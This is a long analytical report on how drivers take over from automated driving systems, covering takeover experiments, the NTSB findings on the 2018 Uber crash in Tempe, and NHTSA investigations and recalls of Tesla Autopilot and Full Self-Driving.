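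A driver assistance system that handles nearly everything may leave its driver less prepared for the situations it can't handle than a simpler system would. The comparison is between separate experiments that used the same obstacle and manoeuvre but different groups of people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The timing of the request also helps to explain why earlier simulator studies gave more alarming results. In many of them the request came when the hazard appeared, leaving the driver seven seconds or less to respond. The driver had to put down a phone and find the wheel while approaching the hazard, whereas drivers in the manual comparison group had their hands on the wheel from the start. Some of what looked like impaired driving after automation may have been the time drivers needed to get ready. Pipkorn acknowledges that her experiments cannot fully separate the effect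 of getting ready before the hazard appears from the effect of having more time in total, because her drivers had both advantages.

Simulator studies have tended to find that people take over more slowly when they have longer to do it, but in Pipkorn's Swedish test, drivers took about as long to switch the automation off with 18 seconds as with 9. Pipkorn thinks simulator drivers waited until they needed to act because they could often see the hazard and override the automation just by steering or braking. Her drivers had to hold down two buttons first, and they responded to the request itself. If she is right, an earlier request gives drivers time to look around, provided the car can detect the problem that far ahead.

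### Experts who kept watching

Level 3 drivers may look away from the road, but they do not have to. The on-road study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues had eight participants, all professional driving assessors who train examiners for the Dutch licensing authority. They sat in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and pedals and a screen showing the road ahead. While the car was in traffic jams, they said what they were thinking.

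The drivers received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests to take over, and they took over another 43 times without a request. They often did so because the car had left a large gap ahead, which they thought would annoy other drivers, or because they wanted to keep up with the traffic. They kept checking the mirrors while the automation was active, and one said, "Hands-off, brain-off; for me that doesn't work."

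Takeover requests without a visible cause confused the assessors. They looked around for a danger, and one wondered what he was doing wrong. Drivers might not have to search for the cause if the request included a reason. Another assessor tried to take over too early, pressing the buttons while the screen was still changing, and got no response.

The eight expert assessors had to comment on the traffic, so they were unlikely to stop watching it. One attributed his alertness to professional habit, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check their mirrors less. In the Swedish public-road experiment, where drivers could do what they liked, only 38% of the requests arrived while the driver was looking at the road. The assessors' behaviour is better evidence of what a licensing authority might want to teach than of what most Level 3 drivers will do.

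### Simulators and real roads

Drivers have often responded faster on real roads than in simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study with this result, and other studies in which people became faster over several rides. Liang and colleagues compare the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The average of the manufacturers' takeover times was 1.14 seconds, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the research literature.

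That comparison mixes different people and different kinds of takeover, so the road may account for only part of the gap. In one exception, Rydström and colleagues gave requests in San Francisco traffic to drivers with no training or previous experience with the system, who took considerably longer than the trained drivers in Sweden.

Simulators tend to show the direction of an effect correctly but not its size. If drivers slow down in a simulator when the road narrows, they will probably slow down on a real road too, but by a different amount. Many simulators do not reproduce the forces a driver feels when braking or turning, and people may take more risks when they know they cannot get hurt. The error in size matters most to anyone who wants to put a time measured in a simulator into a specification.

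Researchers cannot put a dangerous obstacle in front of an unsuspecting driver on a public road, so the Swedish public-road experiment contained no emergency. Its drivers always switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but the experiment did not test whether they were then ready to swerve. They were slow to look back at the road, which is a reason to doubt that they were. An earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues also found that drivers looked at the road less after a takeover.

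### How many drivers would miss the deadline

In one of the Swedish experiments, the drivers had an explicit deadline. Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 people play a game in a car that was driving itself towards a set of traffic cones. Each driver took over twice, once after 4.5 minutes of automation and once after 14 minutes. Each time, they had 6 seconds to switch the automation off, and a shrinking red bar showed the time left. A driver missed the deadline in only one of the 34 takeovers.

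Drivers missed one of the 34 takeovers, or 2.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 15%. That was one driver in 17, or 5.9%, with an interval reaching 29%. A manufacturer could not tell from an experiment this small whether a 6-second limit would fail one driver in a thousand or one in five.

The table below gives rough estimates for other deadlines, using the review's means and standard deviations for drivers who were reading. The estimates are based on the assumption that these drivers' times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data in which a few values are much larger than the rest.

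| Time budget | Young drivers who would need longer | Older drivers who would need longer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 9% | 16% |
| 7 s | 5% | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.8% | 1.2% |

These drivers were under no time pressure, so some would probably have been quicker with a tighter deadline. The estimate for the slowest drivers, who matter most, also depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A symmetrical bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of the older drivers above 10 seconds, instead of 1.2%.

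The slowest driver in Pipkorn's experiments took 11.6 seconds to switch the automation off, longer than the 10 seconds that the UN rules require for lane keeping systems. That driver was on the test track and presumably had the 18-second warning, because with the 9-second warning the car would have reached the obstacle first.

### Why experiments rarely catch a driver who never responds

The Swedish public-road experiment produced about 120 takeovers, and nobody took longer than 10 seconds. If one request in a thousand went unanswered in ordinary use, an experiment of this size would still have an 89% chance of having no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 requests without a failure, and the requests would have to be independent, which four requests to the same person are not.

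The participants also had unusually good reasons to respond. They knew that they were in a study, most had practised the takeover, and a researcher or safety driver was usually in the car. All the Swedish participants worked for Volvo Cars, although not on automated driving. The longest automated drives lasted about half an hour, and the public-road drives took place in daylight. None of the experiments tested drivers who fall asleep after months of uneventful use. The cone experiment gave a hint that longer use might make it harder to switch the automation off. Four drivers needed a second attempt after 14 minutes, whereas everyone managed it the first time after 4.5 minutes.

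Researchers also remove some failures from their data. In the simulator study with 57 drivers, Liang and colleagues excluded 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver had either taken control before the request or forgotten to press the mode switch. Azimi and colleagues excluded any trial in which they could not identify a control input. Both exclusions make sense in a study of how people take over, because a takeover that never happened has no duration, but the excluded trials may be the most important ones for a hazard analysis.

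| Type of unsafe control action | Example | What happens to it in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The driver makes no input, or forgets the mode switch | The researchers exclude the trial |
| Provided | The driver brakes much too hard | It counts as a fast takeover if time is the only measure |
| Wrong timing | The driver switches the automation off before looking at the road | It counts as a completed takeover |
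| Wrong duration | The driver takes the wheel and lets go too soon | Takeover time misses it, because the clock has already stopped |

Takeover time measures only one failure well, taking over late. To help with the other failures, researchers could report every excluded trial with its reason and publish individual times alongside the averages, so that a manufacturer can count how many drivers would have missed a particular deadline.

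## The Tempe crash: a test operator who was not watching

Unlike the drivers in the takeover experiments, Rafaela Vasquez was doing a routine job. She supervised an automated test car for Uber, alone at night, on an 18-kilometre loop she had already completed 73 times. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber intended the system to drive the car, a Volvo XC90, by itself on mapped routes, which would make it Level 4, but the prototype still needed a safety driver.

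The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had access to the car's data and to video of the operator's face. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
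|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects her; classified as "other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
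| 1.5 | Classified as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified as a bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Turns the wheel to the left |
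| 0 | Impact at 63 km/h | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The software predicted where an object would go from its class and its earlier positions. Each time it changed Herzberg's class, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. The designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians intending to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing by tracking a pedestrian's movement, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

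Uber had added the one-second delay, called action suppression, because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay applied when avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Afterwards, the car braked up to those limits only if this would prevent the crash, and would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

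Removing the delay alone would have made little difference. At the permitted rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to its maximum, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. The more serious failure was that the system recognised the danger so late.

### An alert that could not help

The system did have takeover requests. It gave an audible alert before the car left the mapped area, and another if a sensor or other component failed. Neither condition applied in Tempe, because the car was on its route and reported no faults.

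Uber had designed no takeover request that could reach the operator in time in an emergency like this one. The system gave no alert when action suppression began. It alerted the operator only if the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash once the one-second suppression had ended. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* quotes the NTSB's preliminary report: "The system is not designed to alert the operator." The final report corrects this slightly, since an alert did sound 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez began to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, so she was probably reacting to what she had seen rather than to the sound.

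She therefore had to notice the fallback trigger herself. An alert might have helped. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert at the first radar detection, she would have had 2.6 seconds left to brake. But this estimate relies on a single response, and she may have been watching the road when the earlier alert came.

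### What an attentive operator could have done

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the crash site. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver who began braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. This limit seems cautious. It is roughly the time to impact minus the 2.1 seconds needed to stop, but a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed. On the same figures, full braking 2.7 seconds after the bend would still have been enough, although no driver reaches full braking instantly.

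Herzberg appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the crash look harder to avoid than it was. Investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the video suggests. A police officer driving at 8 km/h could see a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. That officer knew what to look for, so the test shows that she was visible but is weak evidence of how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

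Being attentive might not have been enough either. Some drivers in the Swedish test-track experiment hit the obstacle while watching the road. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. An operator who followed this closely might have held off while Herzberg was still in the next lane. The NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time is reasonable for someone who was watching the road and ready to distrust the car.

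### The unsafe actions of the operator, the system and Uber

All the actions in the table lead to the same hazard, that the car comes too close to a person.

| Controller | Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Wrong timing | The operator takes control too late when a pedestrian is crossing into the car's path and the automation is not braking for her |
| Automated driving system | Not provided | The system does not brake for a pedestrian when she is crossing into the car's path |
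| Uber | Provided | Uber disables the Volvo's emergency braking when its own system cannot fully replace it |
| Uber | Provided | Uber sends out a single operator when nobody is checking whether operators watch the road |
| Uber | Not provided | Uber does not review video of its operators when they are working alone |

The operator's action counts as late because she did steer, but only 0.02 seconds before the impact. An analyst who chose braking as the control action could reasonably write "not provided", since she braked only after the car hit Herzberg. In either case, the phone and the late alert belong in the loss scenario.

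Months before the crash, Uber removed the safeguards that might have prevented it when the operator and the software both failed, but this did not make the crash inevitable.

### Why nobody was watching

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and Vasquez spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

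Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later said she was reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Either way, her eyes were off the road, but if her lawyers were right, the distraction came partly from her job.

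The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The research it cites, which covers settings from air traffic control to a ship that ran aground, shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Making a prototype more reliable can therefore make its operator worse at supervising it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the tablet had displayed no requests for Vasquez to act in the last 19 minutes before the crash.

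The operator's show was already streaming when the car entered the public road, so complacency that built up during one monotonous drive cannot fully explain her inattention. Months of uneventful trips may have persuaded her that it was safe to stop watching the road. To stop watching for that reason is a decision as well as a lapse of attention, and the NTSB calls the 26.5-second look deliberate.

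Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the first person a tablet for recording events and removed the second, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to record events, and had no colleague to notice if she stopped watching.

Once operators worked alone, there was also no colleague in the car to report them for breaking the rules. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings and usually did so only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company therefore knew that some operators used their phones, but investigators found no evidence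 that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two sets of radars could interfere and that the brakes could not prioritise between two commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in a British research centre's track test, the car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing that December.

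### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that three failures at Uber contributed to the crash, namely poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The other factors the NTSB named were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

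It made six recommendations:

- NHTSA should require developers to submit a safety report before testing on public roads, and should evaluate the reports, including the plans for monitoring operators.
- Arizona should require an application that explains how the developer will deal with inattentive operators, and have experts review it before granting a permit.
- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should urge other states to do the same.
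- Uber should finish setting up its safety management system.

When the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash, Arizona still let other developers test with a single operator as Uber had done.

### The criminal case

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors passed the case to Yavapai County because Maricopa had taken part in a safety campaign with Uber. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) reports that the Yavapai prosecutor found no basis for charging the company on 4 March 2019. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that she also said the police should investigate the operator further.

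Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a crash was "not a question of if but when" with no second employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road.

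### Did the operator absorb the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility. This protects the technology's reputation and hides the people who designed and managed it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and she thinks this case may fit the pattern.

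One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators acted on misleading information. Elish does not claim that operators are always blamed. When the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The public learned of those accidents slowly, after inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. She expects operators to be blamed more after a sudden, highly publicised accident.

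Tempe was such an accident. Within days, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report and was more concerned with public perceptions of blame than with legal liability. She questioned whether anyone should have had the safety driver's job, given how badly people take over at the last moment.

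One could reply that Uber paid Vasquez to watch the road. She had completed three weeks of training, which included track exercises with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. Uber prohibited phone use and told operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. The NTSB ruled out fatigue and lack of knowledge as factors. Elish's definition concerns people with limited control over the automation, but Vasquez could have overridden it at any moment by braking. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have got the information she needed by looking at the road.

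This reply justifies holding her responsible for not watching, but not Uber's reliance on her. Visual Expert, a website run by a vision specialist, argues that the NTSB's conclusion about the operator contradicts its own account of how badly people supervise automation. The contradiction is less stark than Visual Expert suggests, because someone who is poor at sustained watching can still choose not to stream television. But the evidence that people supervise automation badly means Uber should have expected some operators to stop watching, especially after catching 18 of them with phones.

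Elish's claim about how the legal system distributed responsibility is better supported. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, attributed the crash to the operator, Uber, the pedestrian and the state, but only the operator was convicted in the criminal case. Punishing her did not fix the software. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, and the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time, without the operator acting.

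## Tesla driver assistance: inattention, late action and override

Uber paid its test operator to watch the road and gave her three weeks of training. Tesla sells ordinary car owners automation that needs the same supervision, and relies on the car to check that they are watching.

### What Autopilot and Full Self-Driving ask of the driver

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also uses cameras to respond to traffic signals and pedestrians. Tesla classes both as Level 2, so the driver must supervise them at all times. According to Insurance Journal, Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and that drivers must be fully attentive, with their hands on the wheel. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a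 grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that Tesla added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name after regulators and car experts called the old name misleading.

The car checks the driver's attention by measuring torque, the turning force that the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. Newer cars also have a cabin camera that watches the driver. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives increasingly insistent warnings, and Autopilot eventually switches itself off. Since a recall in December 2023, a driver who lets this happen several times loses Autopilot for a week.

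### Hazards in plain view

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after Teslas crashed where emergency crews were working. It closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 with *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which covers about two million cars. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The 489 also include 75 crashes involving a test version of FSD, so the findings are about Autopilot.

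NHTSA sorted the other 467 crashes into three groups. The last column of the table adds the driver's unsafe control action that best fits each group.

| What happened | Crashes | Driver's unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | Takes over too late or not at all |
| The Tesla lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | Hands over when the road is too slippery |
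| The driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 | Does not keep steering after the override |

All 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died, belong to the first group. For 109 crashes in that group, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results.

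| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The investigators could also determine how the driver reacted in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the same was true of steering. At least 60% of these drivers therefore neither braked nor steered before the last second. NHTSA's figures do not separate drivers who took over late from those who never took over.

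In one of the fatal crashes, in July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of an articulated lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

NHTSA infers from these crashes that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged in driving. The inference is strong where the hazard was visible for ten seconds. It is less certain for the 42 crashes with two to five seconds' warning, because drivers in experiments often needed that long to take over, and some attentive drivers on the Swedish test track still hit the obstacle. In its closing summary, NHTSA states that an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid all 211 crashes or reduce their severity, but it had measured the available time in only about half of them.

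In June 2022, NHTSA said that most drivers in the crashes under review had complied with Tesla's alerts before they crashed (Insurance Journal, 2022). A driver can therefore satisfy Tesla's attention monitoring and still not be ready to take over.

### Overriding the steering by accident

In the 111 crashes involving accidental overrides, the driver turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed with nobody steering, a hazard that the Volpe analysts called "Absence of Lateral Control Input". If the driver does not notice that Autosteer is off, this is mode confusion. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after the override.

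The torque check may contribute to the problem, because drivers have to turn the wheel slightly to show that their hands are on it, and turning it too far cancels the automated steering. NHTSA does not make this connection, and its figures cannot show how many overrides began with a driver responding to a warning.

Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. In the competing Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused when the driver steered and resumed automatically afterwards. The agency called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere.

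### The 2023 recall

Tesla recalled all the cars on 12 December 2023, conceding that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five parts of the remedy, a software update.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| The driver does not notice that Autosteer is off | An optional setting makes an accidental override cancel the cruise control too, so the car slows down noticeably |
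| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| The driver stops paying attention just after switching on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| The driver stops paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera |
| Warnings are small and easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y only |

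The first change is the most promising, because the driver can feel the car slowing without looking at the screen. But Tesla left the setting off by default in cars already on the road, so owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on. NHTSA's testers found that a driver could switch it off again while driving.

On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, announced in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the update: nine frontal collisions, six losses of grip and five accidental overrides. All three types of crash from the original investigation had therefore continued, although 20 crashes cannot show whether they had become rarer. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla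 had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven with and without Autopilot and the number of warnings and suspensions. These figures would be the best available evidence on the recall. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024), Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire first response, so there is no public version.

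NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, almost 99%, had received the remedy by January 2026. That is an excellent result for a recall, but it measures only installation. As of December 2026, NHTSA appears to have published no conclusion on whether the remedy works.

### Full Self-Driving: warnings just before the crash

NHTSA's main investigation of FSD concerns fog, glare and other conditions that impair the cameras. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, a stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired, or warned the driver only immediately before impact.

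Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility. It began work on the update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting that crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In the next stage, NHTSA (2026) will examine which cars have the update and what warnings it gives.

At Level 2, the driver must watch the road even if the car's warning comes late. But fog also hides the road from the driver, who may infer from the car's steady speed that the cameras can see further than the driver can. The driver's unsafe action is then a late takeover, caused partly by the missing warning.

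A second investigation covers 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws while using FSD. In some, the car moved into an oncoming lane with little notice, and NHTSA is assessing whether drivers had time to respond. Even an attentive driver cannot prevent a manoeuvre that leaves no time to react. Tesla was still preparing its crash data in early 2026 and obtained an extension to 9 March, according to NHTSA (2026).

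NHTSA has also closed one investigation without a recall. In July 2026, it ended its inquiry into sudden slowing, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Four recent crashes, sorted by type

The press reported the following crashes as failures of Tesla's automation or of the people supervising it. The evidence is much stronger for some crashes than for others.

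| Crash | Established | Stated by the driver or unknown | Driver's unsafe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfield, California, October 2026 | The Tesla passed flares and cones and hit a parked patrol car | The driver says that he was asleep and FSD was on | Not provided, if his account is right |
| Katy, Texas, June 2026 | The driver pressed the accelerator fully, overriding FSD | The driver told police that he had passed out | Provided: accelerates towards a junction where he has to turn |
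| Seminole County, Florida, October 2025 | The Tesla stopped in a live lane and a lorry hit it | Why the car stopped | Cannot be classified |
| Mesa, Arizona, October 2025 | The Tesla stopped in a live lane and a pickup truck hit it | Why the car stopped | Cannot be classified |

Shortly before midnight, California Highway Patrol officers had closed several lanes of Interstate 80 after a fatal crash. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* describes dashcam footage of a Tesla speeding past the flares and cones into the back of a parked patrol car. Two officers standing behind the car ran clear, and two inside were seriously injured but left hospital the next day. Investigators said the 22-year-old driver had not been drinking or taking drugs.

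The footage cannot show whether FSD was on or whether the driver was asleep. If he was right about both, he failed to take over because he was asleep, and the car's monitoring neither woke him nor stopped the car in time. If FSD was off, he had not handed over control, and this was an ordinary crash caused by a sleeping driver. Data from the car should show whether FSD was on.

The driver in Katy, Texas, also told police that he had been using self-driving. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, replied on social media that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms, using data recovered from the car, that FSD was engaged, that the driver overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at over 70 mph (113 km/h)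 on a street with a 30 mph limit. The car went straight on at a junction where it had to turn right, hit a house and killed Martha Avila, 76.

The pedal data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have meant to speed up, mistaken it for the brake, or slumped onto it after losing consciousness. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggests but does not prove that he meant to speed up. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

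The NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has yet to determine the probable cause, as Covering Katy News points out, although The Next Web also writes that the NTSB found the driver, not FSD, to have caused the crash. The preliminary findings do not show whether the software was still steering when the car failed to turn. If it was, the driver controlled the speed while the automation controlled the direction, and an analyst would need a separate unsafe action for each.

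Drivers need to be able to override the automation, so a car that ignored the accelerator would create other hazards. Better attention monitoring would not have helped if the driver pressed the accelerator deliberately.

Two drivers died in separate crashes after their 2020 Tesla Model 3s stopped on a freeway at night. After the Florida crash, the Highway Patrol could not say why the Tesla had stopped, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025). The connection with driver assistance emerged only in August 2026, when Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash to one of Tesla's filings with NHTSA. Tesla's filings on both crashes list the system as "verified engaged" and the car's speed as zero (Popa, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, 2026).

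"Engaged" is less precise than it sounds. Under an NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order, manufacturers have to report a crash if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, as Gizmodo explains. Several accounts would fit the filings:

- The system braked for something that was not there, and the driver did not accelerate away in time.
- The driver fell ill or asleep, and the car stopped in its lane after unanswered warnings.
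- The driver stopped the car for some reason of their own shortly before the impact.

In the first case, the system acted when it should not have, and the driver then took over too late or not at all. In the second, the designers may have intended the stop, but it left the car exposed to traffic from behind, as happens when a driver does not answer a request from an automated lane keeping system. In the third, the automation might not have failed. The crash narratives could show which account is right, but Tesla has redacted them.

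### How well the safeguards work

Steering-wheel torque has the weakest record as a check on driver attention. Torque sensors can detect a hand on the wheel, but not where the driver is looking. Drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed had satisfied a torque check, and in the Swedish test-track experiment, holding the wheel made no difference to the crash rate.

**Cabin cameras** measure something closer to attention. NHTSA has published only one relevant test of the recall update, and its testers had covered the camera. They found no difference in when warnings began between cars with and without the update. The update may therefore not make the first warning come any earlier for drivers who cover the camera. The test does not show how well an uncovered camera works.

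The test by Llaneras and colleagues gives some support to escalating warnings, but having to switch the system back on demands more of a driver than the larger text Tesla's recall added. NHTSA asked Tesla how it had tested its changes with drivers, but has published no results.

Of these measures, only lockouts penalize drivers for not watching even when nothing goes wrong on the road. In principle, they could stop a bad habit before a hazard appears. But a suspension begins only after three or five forced disengagements, each with the risk that the Volpe analysts found in automatic switch-off. No one outside Tesla knows whether drivers pay more attention after a suspension or only learn how to avoid the next one.

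To answer that question, researchers would need an independent measure of where drivers look, before and after the update. Published warning counts would not be enough, because fewer warnings per kilometre could mean that drivers are paying more attention or that the monitoring has become less sensitive. The second explanation is plausible because Tesla changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks after the recall.

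### What crash reports leave out

Tesla has redacted the narrative, the software version and the operating area from its filings on both stopped cars as confidential business information. Without the software version, readers cannot tell whether Autopilot or FSD was in use. Electrek had the same problem with a fatal crash at 73 mph, which Tesla reported in April 2025. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) added three more cases with redacted records. Companies may have legitimate software secrets, but a plain account of why a car stopped on a freeway seems unlikely to reveal them.

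NHTSA (2025) found that Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. It also told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify all FSD crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling. The agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

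Tesla never learns of some other crashes. Its cars mostly send crash data only when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA calculates that airbags deploy in 18% of police-recorded crashes. A damaged antenna or poor mobile reception can also prevent a report. But most of the other manufacturers that NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers to report crashes, so a simple count of reported crashes can make Tesla look worse than its competitors. NHTSA therefore also compared the circumstances of the crashes, such as how long the hazard had been visible.

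The reports also don't include how far people drove with the system on. NHTSA's figures for the year to August 2023 include 216 crashes in the three Autopilot groups, about 17 or 18 a month. In the four and a half months after the recall began, NHTSA found 20 crashes in updated cars, or between four and five a month. These counts don't show that the recall cut crashes by about three-quarters, because the later count was preliminary, cars received the update gradually, and some reports were probably still to come. The distance driven may also have changed.

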